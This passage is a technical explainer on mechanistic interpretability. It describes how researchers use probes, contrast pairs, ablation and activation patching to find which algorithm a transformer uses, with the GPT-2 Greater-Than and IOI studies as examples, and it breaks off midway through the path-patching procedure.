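# Locating an algorithm inside a transformer in order to test which algorithm the model uses

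## What it means to locate an algorithm inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models are built on transformers. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the numbers the model uses to turn a question into an answer, and nobody writes out the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure by examining and altering what happens inside the network.

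To locate an algorithm inside a transformer, a researcher proposes a step-by-step procedure that the model might be carrying out and identifies the parts of the network responsible for each step. The model's answers alone seldom show which procedure it uses, because different procedures can produce the same answers. For example, a model that gets every sum in a test right may have learned to add, or it may have memorised those sums.

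### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model gives each token's position a vector, which is a list of numbers. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers.

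These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 small has 12. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the vector at each position as a residual stream, because the layers add to it and never replace it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer makes two additions to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

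$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

The sum in the first equation runs over the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, transforms the vectors at those positions with its own matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at $i$. Information therefore travels only forwards. In the prompt "2+5+4=", the position of the 5 can receive information from the 2 but not from the 4.

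The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result scales the neuron's output vector, which is then added to the stream.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final position, $n$, into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum as well:

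$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{Attn}_h W_U + \sum_{\text{layers}} \mathrm{MLP}_l W_U$$

Here $x_n$ is the initial vector at the final position. Every head and MLP layer therefore contributes directly to the score of each possible answer, which is one reason researchers can hope to say how much a given part matters. Each also affects the scores indirectly, because later layers take the altered stream as input, and these indirect effects are harder to trace.

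Weights are the entries of the network's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes while processing a particular input, such as the contents of the residual stream at the position of the 5 or the value of a single neuron there. A model's procedure is stored in its weights but affects an answer only through activations, and evidence about the weights does not automatically apply to the activations, or vice versa.

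### A function and the algorithms that compute it

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and returns $a+b+c$. The network may add $a$ and $b$ first and then add $c$, or it may add $b$ and $c$ first and then add $a$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the first procedure has an intermediate result of 3 and the second has 5, but both return 6. The two procedures give the same answer on every input, so testing the answers can't tell them apart.

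*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) puts the distinction formally. A task is a function from inputs to outputs. An algorithm is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a diagram of nodes and arrows without loops, in which some nodes hold the inputs, some hold the outputs and the inner nodes hold intermediate variables. An intermediate variable is a quantity that the algorithm computes along the way. With $p$ as the intermediate variable, the candidate algorithms for the sum include:

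- $p = a + b$, then output $p + c$
- $p = b + c$, then output $a + p$
- $p = a + c$, then output $p + b$
- $p = a + b + c$, then output $p$

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could sum any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested these candidates to find which partial sum the model forms. Of the three partial sums, $a+b$ fitted best, though it described the model only in part. They suspect that the architecture favours $a+b$ because at the position of $b$ the model has access to $a$ but not yet to $c$. They also note that no list of candidates can be complete, since one can always add useless steps to an algorithm without changing what it computes.

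Cognitive scientists make the same distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. A language model and a person may agree at the computational level, because both solve the task, but differ at the algorithmic level, because they use different representations or search strategies. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty in using language models to explain human thought.

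The answers to addition problems never depend on the order of the steps. In other tasks, the choice of algorithm does affect the answers, but only on kinds of input that nobody has tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules were consistent with every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to have a matching opening bracket before it. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A small third group, all with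 a single layer, used only the first bracket.

The behaviour of that third group is odd because the first-bracket shortcut misclassifies half of the unacceptable strings in the familiar data, so the models cannot have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

A rule and a set of shortcuts can give the same outputs on every input a tester thinks to try, but different outputs on other inputs. Knowing whether a model uses the rule or the shortcuts therefore gives some basis for predicting what it will do in new conditions, which a high test score does not.

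### What a probe can find

One way to look past the answers is to train a probe, a simple model that learns to read some quantity off a network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the linear version as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b_0)$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at one place in the network, $W$ and $b_0$ are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction $\hat{y}$. To look for the partial sum $a+b$, one would run the network on many triples of numbers, record $h$ each time, and fit the probe to predict $a+b$. If the probe then succeeds on fresh triples, the activations represent $a+b$, in the sense that the quantity is recoverable from them.

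This is weaker evidence than it may seem, first because the probe may be computing the quantity itself rather than reading it from the activations. A common check is to train a second probe of the same design on random labels. The accuracy on the real quantity minus the accuracy on the random labels is the probe's selectivity. Geiger and colleagues used this check on BERT, an earlier transformer that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their probes for the relation between two corresponding words, one from each sentence, were close to 100% accurate at nearly every location tested, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. The lower layers carry more information about which words are present, so a probe there could memorise pairs of words.

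Even a selective probe leaves open whether the network does anything with the quantity. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network small enough to settle this by hand. It takes $a$, $b$ and $c$ as inputs and has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = a+b, \qquad h_2 = a+b+c, \qquad h_3 = c$$

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

On the input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on $h_1$ recovers $a+b$ perfectly, but the output weight on $h_1$ is zero, so changing that unit's value would not change the answer. A researcher relying on the probe alone might well conclude, wrongly, that the network gets its answer by adding $a$ and $b$ first. If the output weights were instead 1, 0 and 1, the network would compute the same function and every probe would give the same reading, but the answer would depend on the value of $a+b$ held in $h_1$.

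Only an intervention can separate the two versions: someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. It is possible to build one from the probe itself. In amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction $w$ along which the probe reads the quantity and removes that component from the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model then performs worse, it was probably using information that lay in that direction. If performance stays the same, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer in another way.

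### The "what" and the "where"

An explanation of how a model reaches its answers has to identify both a procedure and where in the network it runs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanistic explanation by these two parts. The "what" is an algorithm that closely approximates the model's behaviour and tracks its internal computation. The "where" specifies which part of the network carries out the algorithm, and how. For the sum of three numbers, the "what" might be "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$". The "where" might be that $a+b$ lies in the residual stream at the position of $b$ after the sixth layer, together with a rule, called an alignment map, for translating the activations there into values of $a+b$. The set of parts and connections that carries out the behaviour is called a circuit.

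The definition assumes that some algorithm simpler than the whole network explains the behaviour, and that a small portion of the network executes it. Researchers have deleted much of a network with little loss of performance, which gives these assumptions some support, but they could still be false for any particular behaviour.

Nobody can check every possible algorithm against every subset of a large network, so researchers usually start with either the location or the algorithm and then look for the other. In the approach Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", the researcher looks for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour when run without the rest of the network, then tries to work out what its components compute, for instance by collecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly. In what they call "what-then-where", the researcher writes down candidate algorithms,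 then searches the activations for a place that responds to interventions as a candidate's intermediate variables would.

A researcher can also combine these approaches. They can give each part of the model an importance score, which measures how much altering that part changes the output, and take the high-scoring parts as the likely location. They then test a few written-out candidate algorithms there. The location comes first, as in where-then-what, but the algorithm comes from explicit hypotheses that can fail rather than from a description of what the circuit appears to be doing.

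### The argument for locating first

Outputs cannot distinguish between the candidate algorithms for $a+b+c$, and a probe may find a sum that the answer does not depend on. Testing the candidates therefore requires experiments on activations at a specific location. The hypothesis that a network adds $a$ and $b$ first makes no specific prediction until it includes the location of the partial sum. Replacing the activations there with those from another input should then change the answer exactly as substituting the other input's value of $a+b$ would. If the other input differs only in $c$, the answer should not change.

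Knowing the location also narrows the search. With a prompt of six tokens, GPT-2 small produces 72 residual-stream vectors, one for each position after each layer, and an intermediate variable may lie in any of them or across several. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic method for choosing which candidate algorithms to test. In practice, researchers write out a handful by hand. Testing each of these in every possible place makes a chance match more likely. Sometimes the location rules out candidates before any test. If the parts with high scores lie at the position of $b$, they cannot contain $b+c$, because no information about $c$ can have reached them.

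Even after we locate the units that matter, we still have to find out what they compute. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second small network, which adds four numbers. One hidden unit sums the first two numbers and another sums the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each unit holds 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a method that computes importance scores from the output's sensitivity to small changes, correctly gives each unit a score of 7, since the two matter equally. But we can't tell from the scores that the units add different pairs of numbers, so we still have to test candidate algorithms.

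### The argument against

The main objection is that researchers must decide what to score before they can locate an algorithm, and this decision already assumes something about the algorithm. If they score whole attention heads, they assume that a head corresponds to roughly one step, and if they score single neurons, they assume that each intermediate variable has its own neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units that researchers use, finds advantages and drawbacks in all of them. Units differ in how fine-grained they are, whether the relevant information has to pass through them, and whether they are native to the model or come from another model trained on top of it.

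Many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property Barez and colleagues discuss as polysemanticity. A high score for such a neuron does not show which of its concepts mattered, so many researchers prefer to score other features, such as directions in activation space, each of which may involve many neurons.

The choice of where to look for an algorithm's variables can decide whether the algorithm appears to fit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects and report whether the relation within one pair, same or different, was also the relation within the other. An obvious candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two verdicts. Researchers could not find the verdicts in sets of neurons, but the candidate fitted when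 they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that a variable could lie along a direction that cuts across many neurons. A study that scored neurons one by one and kept the best might well have missed this structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude more generally that an algorithmic description helps to determine what the relevant parts of a system are. If so, researchers can never fully settle where to look before specifying the algorithm they are looking for.

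Li and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether predicting a model's behavior requires locating the components that cause it. In some of their bracket models, they found attention heads whose weights on familiar strings tracked where the nesting went wrong. Models with such heads usually went on to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers switched off heads of this kind, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule. The attention patterns were a good sign of which rule a model followed, even though they were not how the model followed it. This result depended on comparing hundreds of models of the same task, which is rarely possible with a large language model.

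The objection about units is the more serious of the two for anyone studying a single model. But it does not favour what-then-where, because a search for a candidate's variables must also specify which activations can represent them, and Méloux and colleagues found that either order of work can end with several incompatible explanations. It is more reasonable to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis and test it by repeating the scoring with directions in place of neurons, or single heads in place of whole layers, to see whether the same positions and depths of the network still stand out.

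## Defining the behaviour and choosing the parts to score

Before computing importance scores, a researcher has to choose the behaviour to explain, the prompts to compare, a measure of the model's output, and the parts of the network to score. Each choice affects which parts score highest, so two careful studies of the same model can find different circuits.

The Greater-Than task is a good example because several groups have studied it in GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible next token.

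### Checking that the model does the task

If the model can't do a task, there may be no algorithm to find. Hanna and colleagues therefore began by running GPT-2 small on 10,000 of these sentences. On average, the total probability of valid end years exceeded that of invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points. The same model isn't suitable for studying every task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. It got 92% of prompts right on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", but it got none right on two-digit addition.

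A low score can also come from the format of the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on Greater-Than for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompt ends with the two digits "17". The model has presumably never seen a year split that way, and it produces whitespace, so its score doesn't show whether it can compare numbers.

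The answer should also be readable from a single next-token prediction, which is difficult when a model writes out several steps of reasoning. To address this, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the tokens to which models gave less than 80% probability. Most of these tokens marked a decision, such as which fact to use next, and the researchers studied each kind of decision as a separate behaviour.

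Researchers then commonly discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. When testing candidate algorithms, Mueller and colleagues keep only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. This is sensible because if the model got a sum wrong, its activations may never have held the right partial sum. But the restriction hides any faulty procedure that runs alongside the sound one. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' errors in balancing brackets to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. A researcher who kept only the correct answers would see mostly the cases where the sound mechanisms determined the output.

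Wrong answers can also show what a circuit computes. When Hanna and colleagues reversed the sentence to "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicted numbers above 32, using the same circuit. A filter for correct answers would remove this evidence that the circuit runs even when the correct answer is a smaller number. It is better to report how many prompts the filter removed and keep those prompts for later tests.

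The wording of the prompts also limits the behaviour being studied. The Greater-Than circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year. On a list of rising years, it recovered only 67.8%. Hanna and colleagues raised this to 90.3% by adding another MLP layer and two attention heads. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits had almost no connections in common. A claim that a circuit explains behaviour beyond the template used to find it therefore needs a separate test.

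### Contrast pairs

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one part's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in the output. The two prompts, called a contrast pair, ideally differ only in the thing under study.

Suppose the first prompt is "2+5+4=" and the second is "2+5+3=". Only $c$ differs, so only parts whose activations depend on $c$ can get a nonzero score. A part that holds $a+b$ has the value 7 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing and it scores zero, however much the model relies on it. To find that part, the researcher has to change $a$ or $b$.

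Changing $a$ alone also changes the total, so parts that hold only the final answer will score highly too. Another pair, with "3+4+4=" as the second prompt, changes both $a$ and $b$ but keeps $a+b$ at 7. On this pair, parts that hold $a+b$ or the total score zero, while parts that hold $a$ or $b$ separately can still score. A random second prompt such as "8+1+9=" changes all three numbers and every partial sum at once, so many parts may score highly, and the scores don't show which variable each part holds.

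Experiments support this, though the size of the problem varies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared Greater-Than, where all prompts share one template, with IOI, where they don't. Replacing activations with those from a randomly drawn prompt did relatively little damage in Greater-Than, because any two prompts differ only in the noun and the year. It did much more damage in IOI, because a random prompt has different words at many positions. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the main prompts fixed and took the contrast prompts from unrelated web text. In one task, the old and new circuits shared only 7% of their combined connections. In another, on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the method failed altogether because the web text lacked the multiple-choice format of the main prompts. By contrast, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds of contrast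 in a model of protein sequences and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

A good contrast pair can also separate two variables that normally go together. In a multiple-choice question, the model might first find the position of the right option and then fetch its letter. Suppose the options are lettered A to D in the first prompt and P to S in the second, where the right option is Q, in second place. Patching a part from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer B if that part holds the position, or Q if it holds the letter. Mueller and colleagues use pairs of this kind.

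The same method works for whole strategies. Nguyen and colleagues gave models worked examples of logic problems solved by breadth-first search, which explores all the nearby options before going deeper. For the contrast prompts, they rewrote the examples to follow a different search order, keeping each the same length. The parts that responded were candidates for where the model picks up the search strategy, rather than the facts and rules of the problem.

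The more closely two prompts match, the more parts of the model behave the same way in both runs and so score nothing, such as those that recognise that a name or a number should come next. Replacing an activation with zeros removes this shared information as well. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are x's. The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in another prompt's values has no effect and the connection looks irrelevant. Replacing the values with zeros shows that the connection is essential. Neither result is wrong, since they depend on whether working out positions counts as part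 of the task. However, zeros can also push the network into states that never occur in normal use, and the damage may reflect those states rather than the missing information.

### The contrast year in Greater-Than

Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, so "1732" became "1701". A part that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of all years after 01, including many that are wrong for 1732.

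GPT-2's tokeniser encodes "1700" as one token and "1701" as two. A prompt with 1700 is therefore one token shorter, which shifts every later position, so patching between the two prompts position by position would swap activations from different words. Forcing the split into "17" and "00" would create a token sequence that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and a circuit found with it could include parts that respond to the tokenisation rather than to the comparison of years. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years for this reason.

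Even using 01 as the contrast year affects the results. The attention heads that fetch the start year attend to it unusually little when it is 01. As a result, patching the inputs that determine where these heads attend cut performance by 15%, although in principle the heads should attend to the same position whatever the year. With a more typical contrast year, this part of the circuit might well have looked less important. Using 01 also gives late start years more weight. If the true start year is 05, only the four years from 02 to 05 become wrongly acceptable, whereas if it is 90, 89 years do.

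Later studies kept the convention. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses 01, as does *Beyond Patching* (2026), which extends it to sentences about prices. Agreement between their circuits and the original is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because any peculiarity of 01 affects all of them.

### Measuring the output

The researcher also needs a number that summarizes the model's output. Accuracy measures how often the top answer is right. Another option is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, usually the one that is correct for the contrast prompt.

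These can differ on which part matters more. Take the prompt "2+5+4=", with 11 as the right answer and 10 as the wrong one, and suppose for simplicity that the only other token is "the". The invented figures below show what happens when a researcher sets either of two parts to zero.

| | Logits of 11, 10 and "the" | Logit difference | Probability of 11 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unaltered | 5, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
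| Part A set to zero | 2, −1, 3 | 3 | 0.27 | No |
| Part B set to zero | 4, 3.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |

B has a large effect on logit difference, and A has none. A has about twice as much effect as B on probability, and only A affects accuracy. This is because A makes the model produce a number of some kind, while B makes it favour 11 over 10, so B is the part that someone looking for the addition algorithm wants to find.

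Mueller and colleagues use logit difference for their circuits but note that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure, like the contrast prompt, helps define the task. An advantage of logit difference is that the parts' direct contributions to it add up, apart from the rescaling before the unembedding. However, it ignores all tokens except those being compared, so it can stay high even when the model's most likely next token is irrelevant.

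It is also awkward when there are many right answers. For a start year YY, with $p_y$ as the probability of end year $y$, Hanna and colleagues used two measures:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Cutoff sharpness guards against a model that always answers 99, which would do well on probability difference without using the start year. When the researchers left only their circuit working normally, the probability difference fell from the full model's 81.7% to 72.7%, but cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%.

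If there is no clear set of right answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how far the whole output distribution has moved. Hanna and colleagues consider it harder to interpret and less specific to the task, and Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 67% of the model's performance. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that the second method gave a higher figure when they re-examined a published IOI circuit.

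### Heads, layers and the connections between them

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so scoring all of them takes only 156 measurements for each type of patch. Hanna and colleagues ran such experiments in under an hour on one GPU. They found that a few heads carry the start year to the final position and that the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) do most of the remaining computation. These scores give a good picture of where information travels, but a high score for a whole layer does not show how the layer turns a start year into a set of acceptable end years.

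Scoring the connections between heads and layers gives more detail, since a head may matter only because of what it passes to one later layer. It also gives circuits that match the full model's behaviour more closely. Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits of many sizes differed from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best result. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the result was 0.03 for circuits made of connections and 0.38 for circuits made of whole heads and layers, both found with the same kind of scoring. However, there are many more connections to score than heads and layers.

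Leaving a type of part out of the scoring can rule out an answer in advance. Nguyen and colleagues scored only attention heads because earlier work had found that heads move information and MLP layers store facts. The same assumption would have been a serious mistake in Greater-Than, where the MLP layers do the comparing.

### Neurons

Hanna and colleagues patched each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons in turn, which could take several hours. Patching most of them had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computed greater-than alone. A single neuron can't, because its activation only scales a fixed output vector, while the right pattern of end years changes with the start year. The summed contributions of the top ten neurons roughly approximated greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 came much closer.

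This is evidence that an important part of a circuit can involve only a few neurons. But scoring neurons one by one can miss a variable spread across many of them, as in the network that compared pairs of objects.

### Learned subspaces

A subspace is a set of directions in activation space. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher trains a rotation of an activation vector's coordinates to find a subspace where replacing the values changes the output as a candidate algorithm predicts. DAS can find a variable spread across many neurons, but the researcher needs a candidate algorithm from the start and must run a separate search for each variable and location.

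Mueller and colleagues compared the directions found by DAS with other kinds of part, measuring how often the model gave the predicted answer after an intervention. For the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions, the averages over the layers of Gemma-2 2B were 77% for DAS, 63% for selected single entries of the activation vector, and 44% for the whole vector. DAS has an advantage because it fits its directions to the candidate. No method did well on the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form these methods can't capture.

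DAS training can also find directions that work for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that, for facts GPT-2 XL had memorised, patching along DAS directions often changed the model's answer, but replacing the entire MLP layer did not. Each direction combined two components. One differed between the subjects of the two facts but had no effect downstream, and the other could affect the output. Patching along the direction made the second component change with the first, which did not happen in the layer's ordinary activations. It is therefore worth patching the whole layer too, because an effect that appears only when patching the subspace is suspect.

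### Dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does as well as what it contains. Nobody has to propose the variables beforehand, so these dictionaries are useful for suggesting candidate algorithms.

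The main drawbacks are that researchers have to train the dictionary and that it leaves some of the model's computation in an error term. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The transcoder has 589,824 features, but its token accuracy was only 59%. Researchers can add the error back to preserve the model's output on a prompt, but the error then appears in the circuit as a part with no interpretation.

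The features and the neurons suggested different algorithms for Greater-Than. One feature was active in the task only when the start year was 11, and another promoted even numbers after odd start years. A researcher who saw only these features might propose a lookup table, whereas the neurons seem to make broad contributions that add up to a comparison. Hanna and colleagues had left open whether the model retrieves memorised comparisons. The features don't settle that question, because Goodfire selected them with a single prompt about the year 1711, which favours features specific to 11.

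Dictionary features are not always better than the parts they replace. In the multiple-choice test above, selected autoencoder features reached 51%, below the 63% for single entries of the activation vector. Analyses that score different kinds of part can still identify the same heads and MLPs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced a Greater-Than prompt with transcoder features and again found that MLP 10 and head 1 of layer 9 were important. This agreement is better evidence about location than either set of scores alone.

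All these parts describe activations. Researchers can also divide the weights into components, which bears on where an algorithm is stored.

| Question | Parts to score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the information travel? | Heads and MLP layers, or their connections | Does not show how a layer computes its output |
| How does one MLP layer produce its output? | Neurons | May miss variables spread over many neurons |
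| Does the model use a variable from a given candidate algorithm? | Learned subspaces | May find directions that the model does not normally use |
| What variables might the model be using? | Dictionary features | Leave out whatever is in the reconstruction error |

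## Scoring how much each part contributes to the output

Almost every scoring method rests on one experiment: give one part a different activation while the model processes a prompt, then see how far the output measure moves. If $M(x)$ is the measure on prompt $x$, such as a logit difference, the score of part $c$ is

$$s_c = M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow h) - M(x)$$

where $a_c$ is the part's activation and $h$ is the value that replaces it. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the score is −2, which means the part had been supporting the right answer. Researchers choose $h$ in different ways, and they let the change spread through more or less of the network. Since the experiment needs a separate run for each part, they often skip it and estimate the result from gradients.

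### Ablation

In ablation, the researcher wipes out whatever a part's activation carried about the prompt. The common choices of $h$ are

$$\text{zero: } h = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_c(x_j) \qquad \text{resample: } h = a_c(x_j) \text{ for a random } j$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are other prompts. Each score costs one forward pass, that is, one run of the model from input to output. For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, this makes 157 runs per prompt, including one with nothing changed. Mean ablation also needs $N$ runs beforehand to compute the averages.

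The choice of replacement value matters most for parts that hardly vary. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. Later layers may have come to depend on a constant of about 5, so setting the neuron to zero could do a lot of damage even though it carries almost no information about the prompt. Mean ablation changes the activation by at most 0.1 and gives the neuron a score near zero. But the mean can be a value the model never produces. If a part is at 0 on half of the prompts and at 10 on the other half, its mean is 5. Resampling avoids this by using only values the part actually takes, but one random draw gives a noisy score, so the researcher should average over several.

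Ferrando and colleagues also list the option of taking $h$ from a run on a noisy copy of the prompt. This method is no longer popular. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), it is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than the original study used.

A weakness of ablation in general is that it removes all the information a part carries at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also reflect that the text is English and that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablating a part will affect the output if the part matters for any of these.

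### Activation patching

Activation patching takes $h$ from the contrast prompt $x'$, so $h = a_c(x')$. With "The Louvre is in" as the contrast for the Colosseum prompt, only parts that respond to the landmark can score. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes the procedure as three forward passes:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt and record the output measure.
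3. Run the second prompt again, with one part's activation replaced by the saved one, and record the change.

Only the third step has to be repeated for each part, so scoring $N$ parts takes $N+2$ forward passes.

The researcher can patch in either direction. Noising copies activations from the contrast prompt into the model's run on the main prompt, and a part scores highly if replacing its activations spoils the right answer. Denoising copies activations from the main prompt into the run on the contrast prompt, and a part scores highly if this restores the right answer.

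Noising and denoising can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" only if both words are present. The contrast prompt consists of random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, since corrupting either one loses the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring it brings back the result of all the earlier steps, while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing. A high denoising score therefore doesn't mean that the part produces the answer alone.

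Noising can miss redundant parts. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one has no effect because the other still works, whereas denoising either one restores the answer. Some models also have backup heads, which do little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that normally adds 3 to the right answer's logit would then appear to add only 0.9, which is usually enough to notice the head but not to judge its importance.

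For the sum of three numbers, it is better to start with noising, because the procedure that first adds $a$ and $b$ and then adds $c$ needs both steps. A researcher who suspects that the model also computes $b+c$ as an alternative route should also denoise, or patch both places together.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching a part changes the input of every later part that uses its output, so activation patching measures the part's total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the difference between total and direct effects with three nodes. Node A influences B directly and also through C. Changing the value that both B and C receive from A gives A's total effect on B. Changing only the value that B receives from A, while C keeps its old value, gives the direct effect.

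Suppose $C = 2A$ and $B = A + C$. Raising A from 1 to 2 raises B from 3 to 6, for a total effect of 3. If C is held at 2, B rises only to 4, so the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2.

For the direct effect of a part on the logits, there is a shortcut. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) subtracts the part's output from the final residual stream and adds its output from the other run, just before the last normalisation. No other part can respond. If we ignore the normalisation, the effect on the logit difference between tokens $w$ and $o$ is

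$$\bigl(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\bigr)\,\bigl(W_U[:,w] - W_U[:,o]\bigr)$$

where $W_U[:,w]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$. The same study defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect.

This subtraction works when effects are additive, but they may not be. Let $B = A \times C$ instead, again with $C = 2A$. Raising A from 1 to 2 raises B from 2 to 8, a total effect of 6. The direct effect is 2, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of 4. But changing only the route through C raises B from 2 to 4, an effect of 2. The remaining 2 comes from the two routes acting together, not from either one alone.

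### Path patching

Path patching measures a chosen route on its own. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, introduced the following procedure for the effect of one attention head, the sender, on a later part, the receiver:

1. Run the model on $x$ and on $x'$, saving all activations.
2. Run it on $x$ with the sender's activation taken from $x'$ and every other head held at its value from $x$. Save the value that the receiver would take.
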